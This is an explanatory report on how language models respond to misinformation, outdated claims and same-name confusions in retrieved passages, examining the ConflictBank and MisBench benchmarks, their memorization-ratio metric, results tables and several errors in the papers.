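# How language models respond to misinformation, temporal conflicts and semantic conflicts in retrieved passages

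## Retrieved passages and three ways they can conflict with what a model knows

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches passages from a document collection or the web and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives as input, before the model answers a question. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do many tools that answer questions about a company's files. Developers add retrieval because a model's training stops at some date and because no model retains everything in its training text.

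A model that answers using a retrieved passage can draw on both the passage and what it already knows, and the two can disagree. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The passage may contain false information, be true of a different year, or concern a different person with the same name. A response that suits one of these conflicts can be wrong for another.

### From a question to a prompt

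A typical system first splits each document into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage, and the question, into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system scores each passage by its dot product with the question, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The passages with the highest scores go into the prompt.

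Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, applied this procedure to web pages. For most of their questions, they extracted the full text of the top ten Google results. They slid a window of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) along each page in steps of 256 and kept the window that scored highest against the question. Commercial tools add further steps. According to OpenAI's documentation, its file-search tool rewrites the question to suit a search, splits complicated questions into several searches, runs a keyword search alongside the embedding search and reorders the results. By default the tool adds up to 20 chunks of 800 tokens each, so the model may receive as many as 16,000 tokens of retrieved text.

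A similarity score measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true, what date it holds for or which of several people or things with the same name it describes. An old article on the right subject, or a biography of someone else with the same name, can match the words of a question very well. Cattan and colleagues point out that web search engines do demote some misleading pages.

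The other source is parametric memory, which is what a model can answer from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with no passage in the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) pairs it with a "non-parametric" memory, which in that system was an index of Wikipedia that a trained retriever searched. Anyone who runs the index can replace a page in it at any time, whereas changing what the weights hold takes more training. To find out what is in parametric memory, experimenters usually ask the model the question without any passage.

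The prompt can therefore contain a single passage that conflicts with the model's parametric memory, or two or more passages that conflict with each other. In the second case, the model's memory may match one of the passages or none.

### Three conflicts over one question

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, sorted conflicts by their cause. ConflictBank is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and the paper illustrates it with the question "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?" The default passage supports the original answer and is about the American actress, who won a Primetime Emmy Award for voicing Princess Penelope in *The Simpsons*. The three conflicting passages all support the same substituted answer, the Hugo Award, a prize for science fiction, and say it was for a novel called "Stellar Echoes".

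| Passage | Who Anne Hathaway is | Award | Date of the award | What differs from the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | American actress | Primetime Emmy Award | 2010 | – |
| Misinformation | the same actress | Hugo Award | none given | the award |
| Temporal | the same actress | Hugo Award | 20 April 2033 | the award and the time |
| Semantic | American science-fiction writer | Hugo Award | 2023 | the award and the person |

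A misinformation conflict arises when a passage makes a false claim about the right subject at the right time. Here, a passage in the style of a news report falsely states that the actress won a Hugo for her first novel. The definition covers both a reporter's honest mistake and a passage planted to deceive.

In a temporal conflict, the passage's claim holds for a different time than the one the question concerns. In the example, the actress writes her novel in 2032, late in her career, and collects the prize a year later. Su and colleagues chose future dates so that the claims would not contradict newer facts that a model might already have learned. Most temporal conflicts outside the laboratory instead involve passages that were true when written but are now outdated.

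A semantic conflict arises when a passage uses the same name for a different person or thing, with a description that shows the difference. The benchmark invented the science-fiction writer, but shared names are common. William Shakespeare's wife, for example, was also called Anne Hathaway. Su and colleagues define the category more broadly, as any conflict caused by words with several meanings. Their definition would include an example from Cattan and colleagues, the question of what "CI" means in the police, where "Confidential Informant" and "Circle Inspector" are both right answers.

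The Hathaway question is slightly artificial, since a person can win both an Emmy and a Hugo but cannot have two birthplaces. The two awards conflict in ConflictBank because the benchmark keeps only one object for each pair of subject and relation, so "received" has a single right answer.

### False, outdated, or about someone else

A false passage and an outdated one can look alike because both give an answer that is wrong today, but only the outdated claim was once true. Two examples from Cattan and colleagues show the difference. For the question of when season 5 of the series *Prison Break* came out, one web page gave the date 30 May 2017. The season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May, so that answer was never right. For the question of how many countries have recognized same-sex marriage, another page gave the number as 32 by 2022. If that count was right for 2022, it is still true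 of that year, but later legislation has made it outdated.

Wikidata and the fact-checking site Snopes also distinguish outdated claims from false ones. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, a guide for editors of the database from which ConflictBank takes its facts, tells them to mark erroneous values as "deprecated". Values that were once correct should be kept without that mark, with start and end dates attached. A school can thus correctly have one student count for 2012 and another for 2021. Snopes has a rating for items whose original verdict later events have made irrelevant, as when a legislature repeals the law that a rumour described. The Wikidata guide's wording can mislead, though, because it uses "outdated knowledge" for claims that people once believed but that were never correct, such as the Earth being the centre of the cosmos, and these count as false by the test above.

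Applying the test requires a date, which passages often lack. Another page in the same-sex marriage example has the sentence "There are currently 37 countries where same-sex marriage is legal". This may well have been true when it was written, but it may be false by the time a retrieval system fetches it, and without a publication date a model has little basis for deciding which time "currently" refers to. The 2033 passage raises a different problem. Nobody can know yet whether its claim will turn out to be true, and a reader in 2026 has good reason to distrust any text that describes an event of 2033 in the past tense. Readers have to accept the benchmark's stipulation that the passage represents a claim about another time.

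The test for a semantic conflict is whether the claim is true of some person or thing with that name. A passage about the writer's Hugo could be entirely accurate without answering the question asked.

A passage that creates a temporal or semantic conflict can be true, in which case a model would be wrong to reject it as false. The right response depends on the question. "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?" contains no date and no description of the person. Most people who ask it probably mean the actress and the awards she has received to date. But if the prompt contains credible passages about two Anne Hathaways, a careful human assistant might ask which one is meant, or give both answers and label each one.

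Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, start from the same premise, that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. They take their list of responses from Cattan and colleagues, who want a model to disregard a source that is wrong, prefer the most recent source where facts have changed, and combine the answers where the question has several. Cattan and colleagues considered clarifying questions but decided against them because they wanted one approach for every kind of conflict. When several people share a name, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, expect a model to recognize this and cover each person. That is sensible for two people, but covering nine would be tedious, and asking which person the user means seems better.

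The rule of preferring recent sources also works only for questions about the present. Someone who wants to know how many countries had recognized same-sex marriage by 2022 needs the older figure. Among the passages about the actress, the one about 2033 has the latest date, so a model that applied the rule mechanically would give the Hugo as its answer.

### Two uses of "explicit" and "implicit"

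Papers on knowledge conflicts often call them explicit or implicit, and the words have two uses that are easy to confuse.

Su and colleagues call a conflict implicit when the passage seems reasonable and closely related to what the model already knows, and they contrast this with explicit factual errors. The passage about the science-fiction writer creates an implicit conflict because it is about a different woman and so doesn't contradict the facts about the actress. The report that the actress herself has won a Hugo is an explicit error.

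Other researchers call a conflict explicit or implicit according to how much reasoning it takes to find. For Yang and colleagues, an explicit conflict takes at most one inference and an implicit one at least two. In an example from *WikiContradict* (2024), a benchmark of contradictions in Wikipedia, one passage contains the word "monotypic" and the other the phrase "species to species". A reader has to recall that a monotypic group has no subdivisions, and then see that the second phrase implies several species. *STALE* (2026), which studies assistants that store what users have told them, uses a similar idea without counting steps. It calls a conflict implicit if a new remark makes an earlier belief invalid, given general knowledge of the world, and the user never flags the change with words like "I no longer". For example, a user might say that she cycles to work every day and later mention,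 without correcting her earlier statement, that her leg will be in plaster until March.

The two uses of "implicit" can give opposite labels to the same item. Yang and colleagues, who apply the term by counting steps, class none of the name collisions in their dataset as implicit, but 37.1 per cent of the misinformation items. Under the other definition, name collisions are a standard case of implicit conflict and factual errors are the standard case of explicit conflict. Readers therefore need to know which definition is meant to interpret a claim that models find "implicit conflicts" hard.

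### Adoption, detection and correctness

This report distinguishes adoption, detection and correctness. A model adopts a conflicting passage when it gives the passage's answer, which is "Hugo Award" in the running example. It detects a problem when it says, if asked, that a passage is false or conflicts with something else. An answer is correct if it is right for the person and date the questioner had in mind.

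A model can do any one of these without the others. If someone asks which award the science-fiction writer Anne Hathaway received, adoption is correct when the prompt contains the passage about her, but a mistake when the passage is the false report about the actress. A model might call that report doubtful when asked about it directly, yet still answer "Hugo Award" to the original question because it was instructed to rely on the passages. If a model answers "Emmy", readers can't tell from the answer whether it considered the passage and rejected it or simply didn't use it.

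Researchers also disagree about whether models should adopt what a conflicting passage says. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". They thought the model should ideally then answer "Taiwan", because they were worried about models that repeat memorized answers after the facts have changed. Following the documents solves that problem, but it is a problem in itself for anyone worried about fabricated news.

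A model can detect that two passages disagree without identifying which one is false, and an outdated passage may conflict with present facts even though it was true when written. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) measures detection as a separate task, but it counts temporal and semantic conflicts as kinds of misinformation, so a model is scored as correct for flagging a passage that could be true under the definitions above.

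For adoption the usual measure is the memorization ratio, which Longpre and colleagues defined on questions that a model had answered correctly before they altered the passage. With the altered passage in the prompt, they sorted the new answers into original, substituted and other, and calculated:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

Suppose a model can answer 100 questions, and an experimenter adds a conflicting passage to each. The model then gives the original answer 12 times, the substituted answer 68 times and something else 20 times. Its memorization ratio is 12 ÷ (12 + 68), or 15 per cent. The higher the ratio, the more often the model keeps its original answer rather than adopting the one in the passage.

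The formula leaves out all other answers. A second model that gave 3 original answers, 17 substituted ones and 80 of some other kind would also score 15 per cent, although the passages had plainly confused it. The score also depends on the choice of questions. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that where a model may not know the original answer, the ratio cannot distinguish one kind of behaviour from another. A model that had never learned of the Emmy would have no original answer to give, so its low score would reflect ignorance more than deference to the passage.

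The ratio also does not measure whether an answer is correct. The 68 substituted answers might all be wrong if the passages were false, or all be right if the questions were about the dates and people that the passages described. If a model asked which Anne Hathaway was meant, its reply would be counted among the other answers, and a multiple-choice test without such an option could not record it.

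Su and colleagues call a model more "sensitive" to a kind of conflict when its memorization ratio for that kind is lower. This differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, which implies noticing a problem. By their definition, a model that answered "Hugo Award" every time would be as sensitive as possible, even if it gave no sign of having detected a conflict.

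## The ConflictBank experiment: how often models adopt the passage's answer

In the ConflictBank paper, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, Su and colleagues claim that language models are more sensitive to temporal and semantic conflicts than to misinformation. They took questions that a model could already answer, added a passage supporting a different answer, and counted how often the model switched.

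The main ConflictBank experiments covered twelve models from four families: Google's Gemma (2 and 7 billion parameters, or weights), Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion), and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 (five sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion). All twelve came out in 2023 or the first half of 2024. The conference version of the paper adds a small test of the August 2024 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. These models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

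### How one fact becomes four passages

Su and colleagues built ConflictBank from a copy of Wikidata from 2 April 2024. Wikidata stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Anne Hathaway", "received the award" and "Primetime Emmy Award". They added Wikidata's short descriptions of the subject ("American actress") and of the object, which gave each fact five parts. They used the 100 most frequent relations and kept one fact for each pair of subject and relation, which left 2,863,205 facts.

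To create a conflict, ConflictBank replaced a fact's object with another of the same type, taken from a different fact with the same relation. It excluded any object that Wikidata also lists as a true answer for that subject. For example, the Hugo could replace Anne Hathaway's Emmy only if Wikidata listed no Hugo for her. In the table, s is the subject, r the relation, o the original object and o′ the substitute, while sd and od are the two descriptions.

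| Kind of claim | Parts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Default | s, r, o, sd, od | – |
| Misinformation | s, r, o′, sd, od | the object |
| Temporal | s, r, o′, sd, od, start date, end date | the object, plus a time span in the future |
| Semantic | s, r, o′, sd′, od | the object and the description of the subject |

A language model, Llama 3 70B, wrote the new subject descriptions. Its instructions contained a worked example about Franck Dupont, a French politician on the municipal council of Zouafques. In the substituted claim, Dupont is Governor of Taraba State in Nigeria, and the new description, "Nigerian politician", refers to a second Franck Dupont, invented to fit that job.

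The same model then wrote all the passages, including the default ones, in the style of a Wikipedia entry, a news report or a book. This took 120 hours on 16 GPUs. Passages written from scratch are more coherent than those Longpre and colleagues made by swapping a name in an existing passage, because the rest of the text may not fit the new name after a swap.

The writing instructions for misinformation and semantic passages are identical except for the description of the subject. Both ask, for example, for a news article that fits the claim and includes fictional interviews, events and data. One set describes Hathaway as an actress and the other as someone whose work suits the prize. The comparison is well controlled, although the second description makes the claim more believable, since a science-fiction writer is more likely than an actress to win a Hugo. The instructions for temporal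 passages instead ask for a realistic future scenario, so if models treat these passages differently, the cause could be the writing as well as the date.

### What the filters removed

The first of three filters removed Llama's refusals to write a passage, identified by phrases such as "I apologize". The second used a smaller language model to check whether each passage supported its claim. These two steps left Su and colleagues with 7,453,853 passages: 1,991,218 default, 1,878,340 misinformation, 1,650,026 temporal and 1,934,269 semantic. The temporal group shrank the most, by about 42 per cent.

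The third filter was a classifier, trained on an earlier collection of conflicts, that judged whether each conflicting passage contradicted the default one. The team checked 200 of its decisions by hand and found more than 95 per cent correct. A question stayed in the benchmark only if it had an acceptable passage of every kind. That left 553,117 questions, about 19 per cent of the original facts.

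This last filter works better for misinformation than for temporal or semantic conflicts. An accurate passage about a novelist called Anne Hathaway does not contradict the claim that the actress won an Emmy, and neither does a passage about an award in 2033. A perfect classifier would therefore have rejected many semantic and temporal passages. The filter kept the passages that looked like contradictions, so the benchmark may contain too few that make it obvious they concern a different person or date.

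Five volunteers also examined 200 random examples and found one ambiguous case. The false claim was that the engineer Daniel Rousse had worked for the Technical University of Liberec, but in the passage he takes a doctorate there and then teaches at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, the original answer. A model that followed the passage would choose the Montreal school, and its answer would count as reliance on memory in the memorization ratio. Su and colleagues kept such passages. If one in 200 is typical, they could raise a ratio by at most about half a percentage point.

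### The multiple-choice test

Each question came with four options. For "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?" they were the Hugo Award, the Primetime Emmy Award, the PEN/Faulkner Award for Fiction and "uncertain". (The paper's main text describes the last two options as two unrelated objects, but the printed prompts have one such object and "uncertain".) When there was a passage, the instruction was "According to the evidence provided and your knowledge, choose the best choice". The prompt ended with "Answer:", and Su and colleagues took the option letter most likely to come next as the model's choice, so the models could not reason in writing or comment on the passage.

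For each model, the team kept only the questions it answered correctly both without a passage and with the default passage. They wanted to test the model on facts it already held in memory, but a model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. If a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and picks at random among the four options for the rest, it will guess about 125 correctly. About a fifth of its 625 correct answers will then be guesses. The "uncertain" option should reduce guessing if models use it. The paper does not report how many questions remained for each model.

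### One conflicting passage

When the only passage in the prompt conflicted with the model's memory, all twelve models adopted its answer more often than they kept their own. The Llama and Qwen models had memorization ratios below 10 per cent. The Gemma models kept their original answers more often. In every family the ratio was lowest for semantic conflicts. Su and colleagues give exact figures for Llama 2 70B, and the last two columns convert them into numbers of answers.

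| Conflict | Memorization ratio | Original answers per 1,000 counted | Substituted answers per 1,000 counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 9.45% | 95 | 905 |
| Temporal | 7.77% | 78 | 922 |
| Semantic | 3.73% | 37 | 963 |

The model adopted the passage's answer in 905 of every 1,000 cases with misinformation and 963 with a semantic conflict, an increase of about 6 per cent. It kept its original answer two and a half times as often against misinformation as against a semantic conflict, but that ratio concerns only the few answers that did not change. For someone who relies on a system like this, it matters more that the model adopted the answer from a false passage nine times in ten.

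Su and colleagues report no error bars because, they say, they always took the most probable answer, so repeating the test would change nothing. But a different selection of questions could have produced different ratios. With 1,000 counted answers for each kind of conflict, the margin of error on a difference between two ratios would be roughly 2.5 percentage points. That is larger than the 1.7-point gap between misinformation and temporal conflicts, but smaller than the 5.7-point gap between misinformation and semantic conflicts. With tens of thousands of questions, both gaps would be too large to attribute to chance. The same order also appears in several families of models, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

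### A default and a conflicting passage together

In the second experiment the prompt contained the default passage as well as the conflicting one, in random order. Now every model kept its original answer more often than not. These are the ratios, averaged over the three kinds of conflict:

| Family | Memorization ratio, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Gemma (2B, 7B) | 76.46%, 70.14% |
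| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 76.97%, 71.85%, 65.48% |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 75.00%, 68.33% |
| Qwen1.5 (0.5B, 4B, 7B, 14B, 72B) | 77.27%, 69.71%, 69.53%, 64.51%, 60.21% |

Llama 2 70B averaged 7 per cent with the conflicting passage alone. Adding a passage that supported the original answer raised the average to 65 per cent, a far greater change than any difference between kinds of conflict. Choosing between the two passages at random would give 50 per cent. Su and colleagues attribute the excess over chance to confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with what one already thinks.

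The ratio falls as models get larger, and the paper concludes that larger models are more susceptible to conflicting knowledge. But a score closer to 50 per cent could also mean that a larger model gives the two passages more equal weight and relies less on its memory. Whether that is a weakness depends on which passage is right, and the average combines false passages with ones that may be true of another person.

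The order of the passages had a strong effect on the four models for which the team charted it:

| Model | Conflicting passage last | Random order | Default passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 59.70% | 69.97% | 80.93% |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.97% | 65.48% | 92.81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.11% | 68.33% | 84.35% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 40.91% | 59.71% | 78.20% |

All four models gave a passage's answer more often when that passage stood closer to the question. With the conflicting passage last, Llama 2 70B and Qwen1.5 72B chose its answer more often than the original one, while Gemma 7B and Llama 3 70B kept the original answer more than half the time. Out of 1,000 counted answers, Llama 2 70B gave the original one 928 times when the default passage came last and 390 times when it came first. This difference of 54 percentage points is more than nine times the largest gap between kinds of conflict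 in the one-passage test, although a passage's position does not indicate whether it is true or which Anne Hathaway it describes. With the conflicting passage last, the original answer made up 56.44 per cent of counted answers for the smallest Llama 2 model and 38.97 per cent for the largest. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models lean more towards the later passage.

Su and colleagues also write that the larger models show a similar trend by kind of conflict when given two passages, citing ratios of 9.45, 7.77 and 3.73 per cent for Llama 2 70B. Those figures cannot come from the two-passage test, where the model's average was 65.48 per cent and the chart's scale begins at 50. They do fit the chart for a single passage. The mistake is already in the paper's first version. The claim about two passages therefore has no correct number to support it, since the chart has a bar for each kind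 of conflict but prints only the averages.

### GPT-4o on 200 questions

The one model with printed two-passage figures for each kind of conflict is GPT-4o, which Su and colleagues tested on 200 randomly chosen items.

| Passages in the prompt | Misinformation | Temporal | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting only | 5.4% | 5.55% | 2.86% |
| Default and conflicting | 74.07% | 67.74% | 78.26% |

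According to the caption, GPT-4o, like the other models, has its lowest ratio on semantic conflicts. This is true with one passage, where its ratios for misinformation and temporal conflicts are practically equal. But with two passages, its semantic ratio is the highest of the three, so GPT-4o was least likely to choose the substituted answer when the passage was about someone else.

The percentages also seem to come from far fewer than 200 answers. To within rounding, the figures in the first row equal 2/37, 2/36 and 1/35, and those in the second equal 20/27, 21/31 and 18/23. Larger counts in the same proportions would give the same percentages, but all six are unlikely to reduce to such small fractions by chance. A small count would also make sense if GPT-4o had known the answers to only about a fifth of the questions, many of which are obscure. If the fractions are the real counts, GPT-4o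 kept its original answer twice against misinformation, twice against temporal conflicts and once against semantic conflicts. A difference of one answer is not evidence that GPT-4o follows the same pattern as the other models.

The memorization ratio counts only the original and substituted answers, so the fractions would also mean that many responses went uncounted. If the same 37 or more questions were used throughout, at least 14 of the responses to a semantic conflict with two passages were neither. Most of these were probably "uncertain", which is a reasonable reply when the question is about Anne Hathaway and the passages describe two different people with that name.

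The omission seems to matter less for Qwen1.5 4B, one of the models the team trained further on ConflictBank passages. After training on default passages only, it gave the substituted answer 41.79 per cent of the time when both passages were in the prompt, and its memorization ratio was 57.33 per cent. If both figures describe the same answers, the model gave the original answer about 56 per cent of the time and something else only about 2 per cent of the time.

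### Models trained on conflicting text

That further training was part of an experiment on conflicts inside a model's memory. Su and colleagues continued training Qwen1.5 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 1.06 billion tokens of ConflictBank passages. One condition used only default passages. In the others, conflicting passages of all three kinds made up a third, a half or three fifths of the text.

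Training on conflicting text made the models less likely to give the original answer when the prompt contained no passage. Mistral gave the original answer to 58 per cent of the questions after training on default passages alone, 36 per cent when a third of the text conflicted and 30 per cent when three fifths did. For Llama the figures were 54, 37 and 33 per cent. Qwen fell less, from 71 to 61 per cent. (The paper's text gives a drop of 41.5 per cent for Llama 2 7B, which was not part of this experiment. The chart for Llama 3 8B implies about 33 per cent.) When the prompt included the default passage, the models gave the original answer at least 93 per cent of the time, regardless of how much conflicting text they had trained on.

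The team concludes that retrieving a correct passage can make up for a damaged memory. Qwen's results show that a conflicting passage is just as effective at leading the model away from the correct answer. With one such passage in the prompt, Qwen chose the substituted answer 97.5 per cent of the time after training on default text and between 98.2 and 98.5 per cent after training on mixtures that included conflicting text. Its memory already had so little influence that weakening it made hardly any difference. When the prompt contained two passages, with the conflicting one last, adoption started lower and rose more, from 77.5 to 82.1 per cent once a third of the training text conflicted.

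### Questions that name the year or describe the person

The questions in the experiments so far contained neither a date nor a description. Su and colleagues then added a year to the questions for temporal conflicts and a description of the subject to those for semantic conflicts, each matching the conflicting passage. In the running example, the question would now be which award Anne Hathaway received in 2033, or which award the American writer Anne Hathaway received. Both passages were in the prompt.

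| Model | Memorization ratio, original question | Memorization ratio, more specific question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70.27% | 30.94% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.51% | 9.10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.62% | 8.31% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 59.08% | 11.00% |

The text gives the starting figure for Llama 3 70B as 67.52 per cent, a trivial discrepancy. With either figure, the rate at which the model kept its original answer fell from about two times in three to one time in twelve.

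This fall is an improvement because the new question has a different right answer. In the earlier tests, it would have suggested that the model was deferring more to a misleading passage. "Hugo Award" is correct for the writer, and the passage about 2033 gives the right answer to a question about 2033, if one accepts the benchmark's fiction that the passage is accurate. The 83 original answers per 1,000 that Llama 3 70B still gave were therefore mistakes.

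Su and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that models trust external text more when it is specific and detailed. But the detail was added to the questions, not the passages, and a model could do well simply by matching "American writer" in the question to the same words in a passage. The paper lacks a useful control, in which the question would describe the original subject as "the American actress Anne Hathaway". The ratio should then rise towards 100 per cent if models match descriptions, but fall if any added detail makes them defer to the conflicting passage.

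It is also unclear what happened to the misinformation questions, since a false report about the actress has no date or description to set it apart. The caption describes the ratios as averages over all three kinds of conflict. Yet if the misinformation ratio had stayed above 50 per cent, as it should have with two passages and an unchanged question, the average could not have fallen below about 17 per cent, even if the other two ratios were zero. Either the average leaves misinformation out or those questions changed too.

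Despite these gaps, the experiment shows that the larger models could use a date or a description once the question made it relevant. Qwen1.5 4B, after training on default passages, did this much less often. Its ratio fell only from 57.33 to 43.87 per cent, so it still gave the wrong woman's award, or the award from the wrong year, in more than two fifths of the counted answers.

### What "more sensitive" means here

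By Su and colleagues' definition, Llama 2 70B was most sensitive to semantic conflicts because it gave the substituted answer 963 times in 1,000. They add that implicit conflicts "cause more confusion than explicit factual errors", but the experiment did not measure confusion. A confused model might choose "uncertain" or give similar probabilities to several options, and the ratio measures neither. Llama 2 70B chose the substituted answer so consistently that it looks more confident than confused.

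Adopting the passage's answer can be more reasonable in a semantic conflict than in a misinformation conflict. A prompt might contain only the passage about the science-fiction writer, followed by "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?" A person taking a reading test would assume that the question was about the writer and answer "Hugo Award". Giving that answer after the false news report about the actress is wrong. If models make the same assumption as the test-taker, some of the extra adoption in semantic conflicts is reasonable.

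*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), which measures how far arguments in a prompt change models' positions on contested issues, gives a misleading summary of ConflictBank. It reports that models are more sensitive to temporal and semantic conflicts, and explains these as cases where "the date ordering and/or logical structure of the claim doesn't make sense". Readers would probably conclude that models notice impossible dates, but in the one-passage experiment, the twelve models accepted passages about the 2030s slightly more often than plain falsehoods. The semantic passages aren't illogical either, since a novelist could well win a Hugo.

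Triedman and Shmatikov also give the size of the benchmark as 533,000 pairs of claims and passages, but it has 553,117 questions and about 7.45 million such pairs. They make better use of its finding that order has an effect, which is why they shuffle the arguments in their own prompts.

### Future dates, mixed-up awards and later uses

None of ConflictBank's temporal passages is outdated, although Su and colleagues describe temporal conflicts as a clash between outdated and updated information. The passages give answers that have never been right and date them in the future, so no training text could have reported on them. An old web page, by contrast, gives an answer that was once right and that a model may have seen many times in training. Some of the questions also conflict with the future dates. One template asks what position a person "currently or formerly" holds, which rules out a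 job that begins in the 2030s. The temporal ratio of 7.77 per cent therefore shows how Llama 2 70B treated invented reports from the future, not how often models repeat outdated pages.

Later work by Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, *When Facts Change*, comes closer to the practical problem by testing models on facts that changed after their training ended. Yang and colleagues reuse ConflictBank's temporal data, but they define a temporal conflict as one in which every passage is true at its own time, which nobody can yet confirm for a passage about 2033. Results on one set of temporal conflicts also may not carry over to another. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, a replication study for a 2026 information retrieval conference, combined the data and methods of two earlier benchmarks, DynamicQA and MuLan. The findings from MuLan held under both methods, but MuLan's method gave mixed results on DynamicQA's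 data.

Many of the benchmark's relations allow several true answers, as with Hathaway's two awards. A person can take part in many events, an actor can appear in many productions, and a town can have several twin towns. The models could choose only one option, so they had to treat the answers as mutually exclusive.

The paper's one complete example, with full-length passages, is inconsistent too. Its temporal and semantic claims concern the Hugo Award, but their passages describe a Nobel Prize, as does the misinformation passage. The semantic passage makes Hathaway a scientist who wins the prize for chemistry, although her new description is "American writer". The Nobel is not among the four options, so a model that followed any of the three passages could not have chosen its answer. Su and colleagues' first version uses the Hugo throughout the example, which suggests that the error arose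 during revision and does not extend to the whole dataset. Two of the printed test prompts also contain the wrong passages. The one meant to show a conflicting passage contains the default passage, and the one meant to combine a default and a conflicting passage contains two conflicting passages, both supporting the Hugo.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* follows its design. *CoVer* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, turns the 553,117 questions into 1,659,351 test items, three per question, and treats the altered passages as evidence that refutes the original claim. The misinformation passages do contradict the claim, but the semantic passages don't, because they are about someone else.

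## Whether models notice the conflict and choose the right passage

ConflictBank's test records a model's answers but doesn't measure whether the model notices a problem with the passage. Later researchers tested for this more directly by asking models whether a passage is misinformation and by examining a model's internal activations as it processes conflicting passages. They also tested whether models answer correctly when the question makes clear which passage applies.

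### Asking whether a passage is misinformation

*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2025, introduced the benchmark MisBench. MisBench follows ConflictBank's method, including the use of future dates in temporal passages, new descriptions in semantic ones and Llama 3 70B to write them. It adds questions that require combining two facts, such as when a person's father died, and provides every passage in six styles, including a news report, a blog post and a text with scientific references.

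MisBench has 431,113 questions with 24 passages each, or 10,346,712 passages in all. Six of the 24 passages for each question support the original answer, so about 2.6 million passages support true claims, although the abstract describes the whole collection as misinformation.

One example concerns Sebastian Deterding, an interface designer who, in the original claim, attended the University of Hamburg. In the misinformation passage, a kind MisBench calls "factual", he attended Stanford University instead. In the temporal passage he enrols at Stanford in May 2039 and graduates in 2043. The semantic passage describes an American interface designer called Sebastian Deterding, born in California in 1980, who enrolled at Stanford in 1998.

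To test each model's knowledge, the team first asked the multiple-choice questions without any passage. In a separate test, they gave the model one conflicting passage and asked, "Is the given 'passage' a piece of misinformation?" The model had to answer yes or no "according to your own knowledge", with the two options in random order. This prompt included the passage but not the question about Deterding's university.

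The table shows the percentage of conflicting passages that each model labelled as misinformation, for questions about a single fact. The first figure is for facts the model knew, with the figure for facts it did not know in brackets.

| Model | Misinformation | Temporal | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.44 (88.20) | 99.33 (98.93) | 93.96 (89.28) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.15 (60.33) | 85.04 (81.24) | 62.96 (56.29) |
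| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 34.56 (26.42) | 55.61 (47.80) | 43.78 (28.93) |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.21 (16.91) | 36.26 (33.32) | 13.67 (9.45) |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.12 (64.67) | 95.02 (93.26) | 64.07 (52.83) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.48 (67.31) | 93.14 (90.68) | 63.65 (52.07) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.22 (9.47) | 48.32 (45.71) | 16.13 (7.83) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.88 (58.66) | 99.29 (99.26) | 71.16 (56.82) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.23 (43.84) | 77.41 (69.35) | 57.49 (35.86) |
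| Gemma 2 2B | 36.74 (32.86) | 70.36 (63.55) | 29.10 (22.34) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.94 (50.53) | 94.83 (94.21) | 47.20 (38.35) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.50 (31.80) | 68.64 (58.16) | 34.72 (19.38) |

All twelve models flagged temporal passages most often, and they also did so on questions that chain two facts. The order of the other two types varied. When the models knew the fact, seven flagged misinformation more often than semantic passages, and five did the reverse. GPT-4o missed few passages of any kind, while Llama 3 8B missed nearly two thirds of the temporal ones and about six in seven of the semantic ones.

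Detection also varied by subject. Llama 3 70B flagged 94 per cent of the misinformation passages about government but only 61 per cent of those about academic life, which presumably include claims about someone's university.

### How a habit of answering "yes" could produce these scores

The percentages measure only how often the models correctly identified misinformation. A full test of detection would also show the models true passages and count how often they wrongly called them misinformation. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* does not report this false-alarm rate, although the benchmark includes the 2.6 million passages that could have been used to measure it.

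The scores of Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model flags true passages. The 3B model flagged 73.48 per cent of misinformation passages and the 7B model flagged 14.22 per cent. If the 3B model flags about 73 of every 100 passages whether they are true or false, then on 100 false passages and 100 true ones it would classify 100 of the 200 correctly, the same as random guessing. If the 7B model flags 14 of the 100 false passages and only one of the true ones, it would classify 113 correctly, and 14 of its 15 flags would be right. On those assumptions, the 7B model would be the better detector despite its much lower score.

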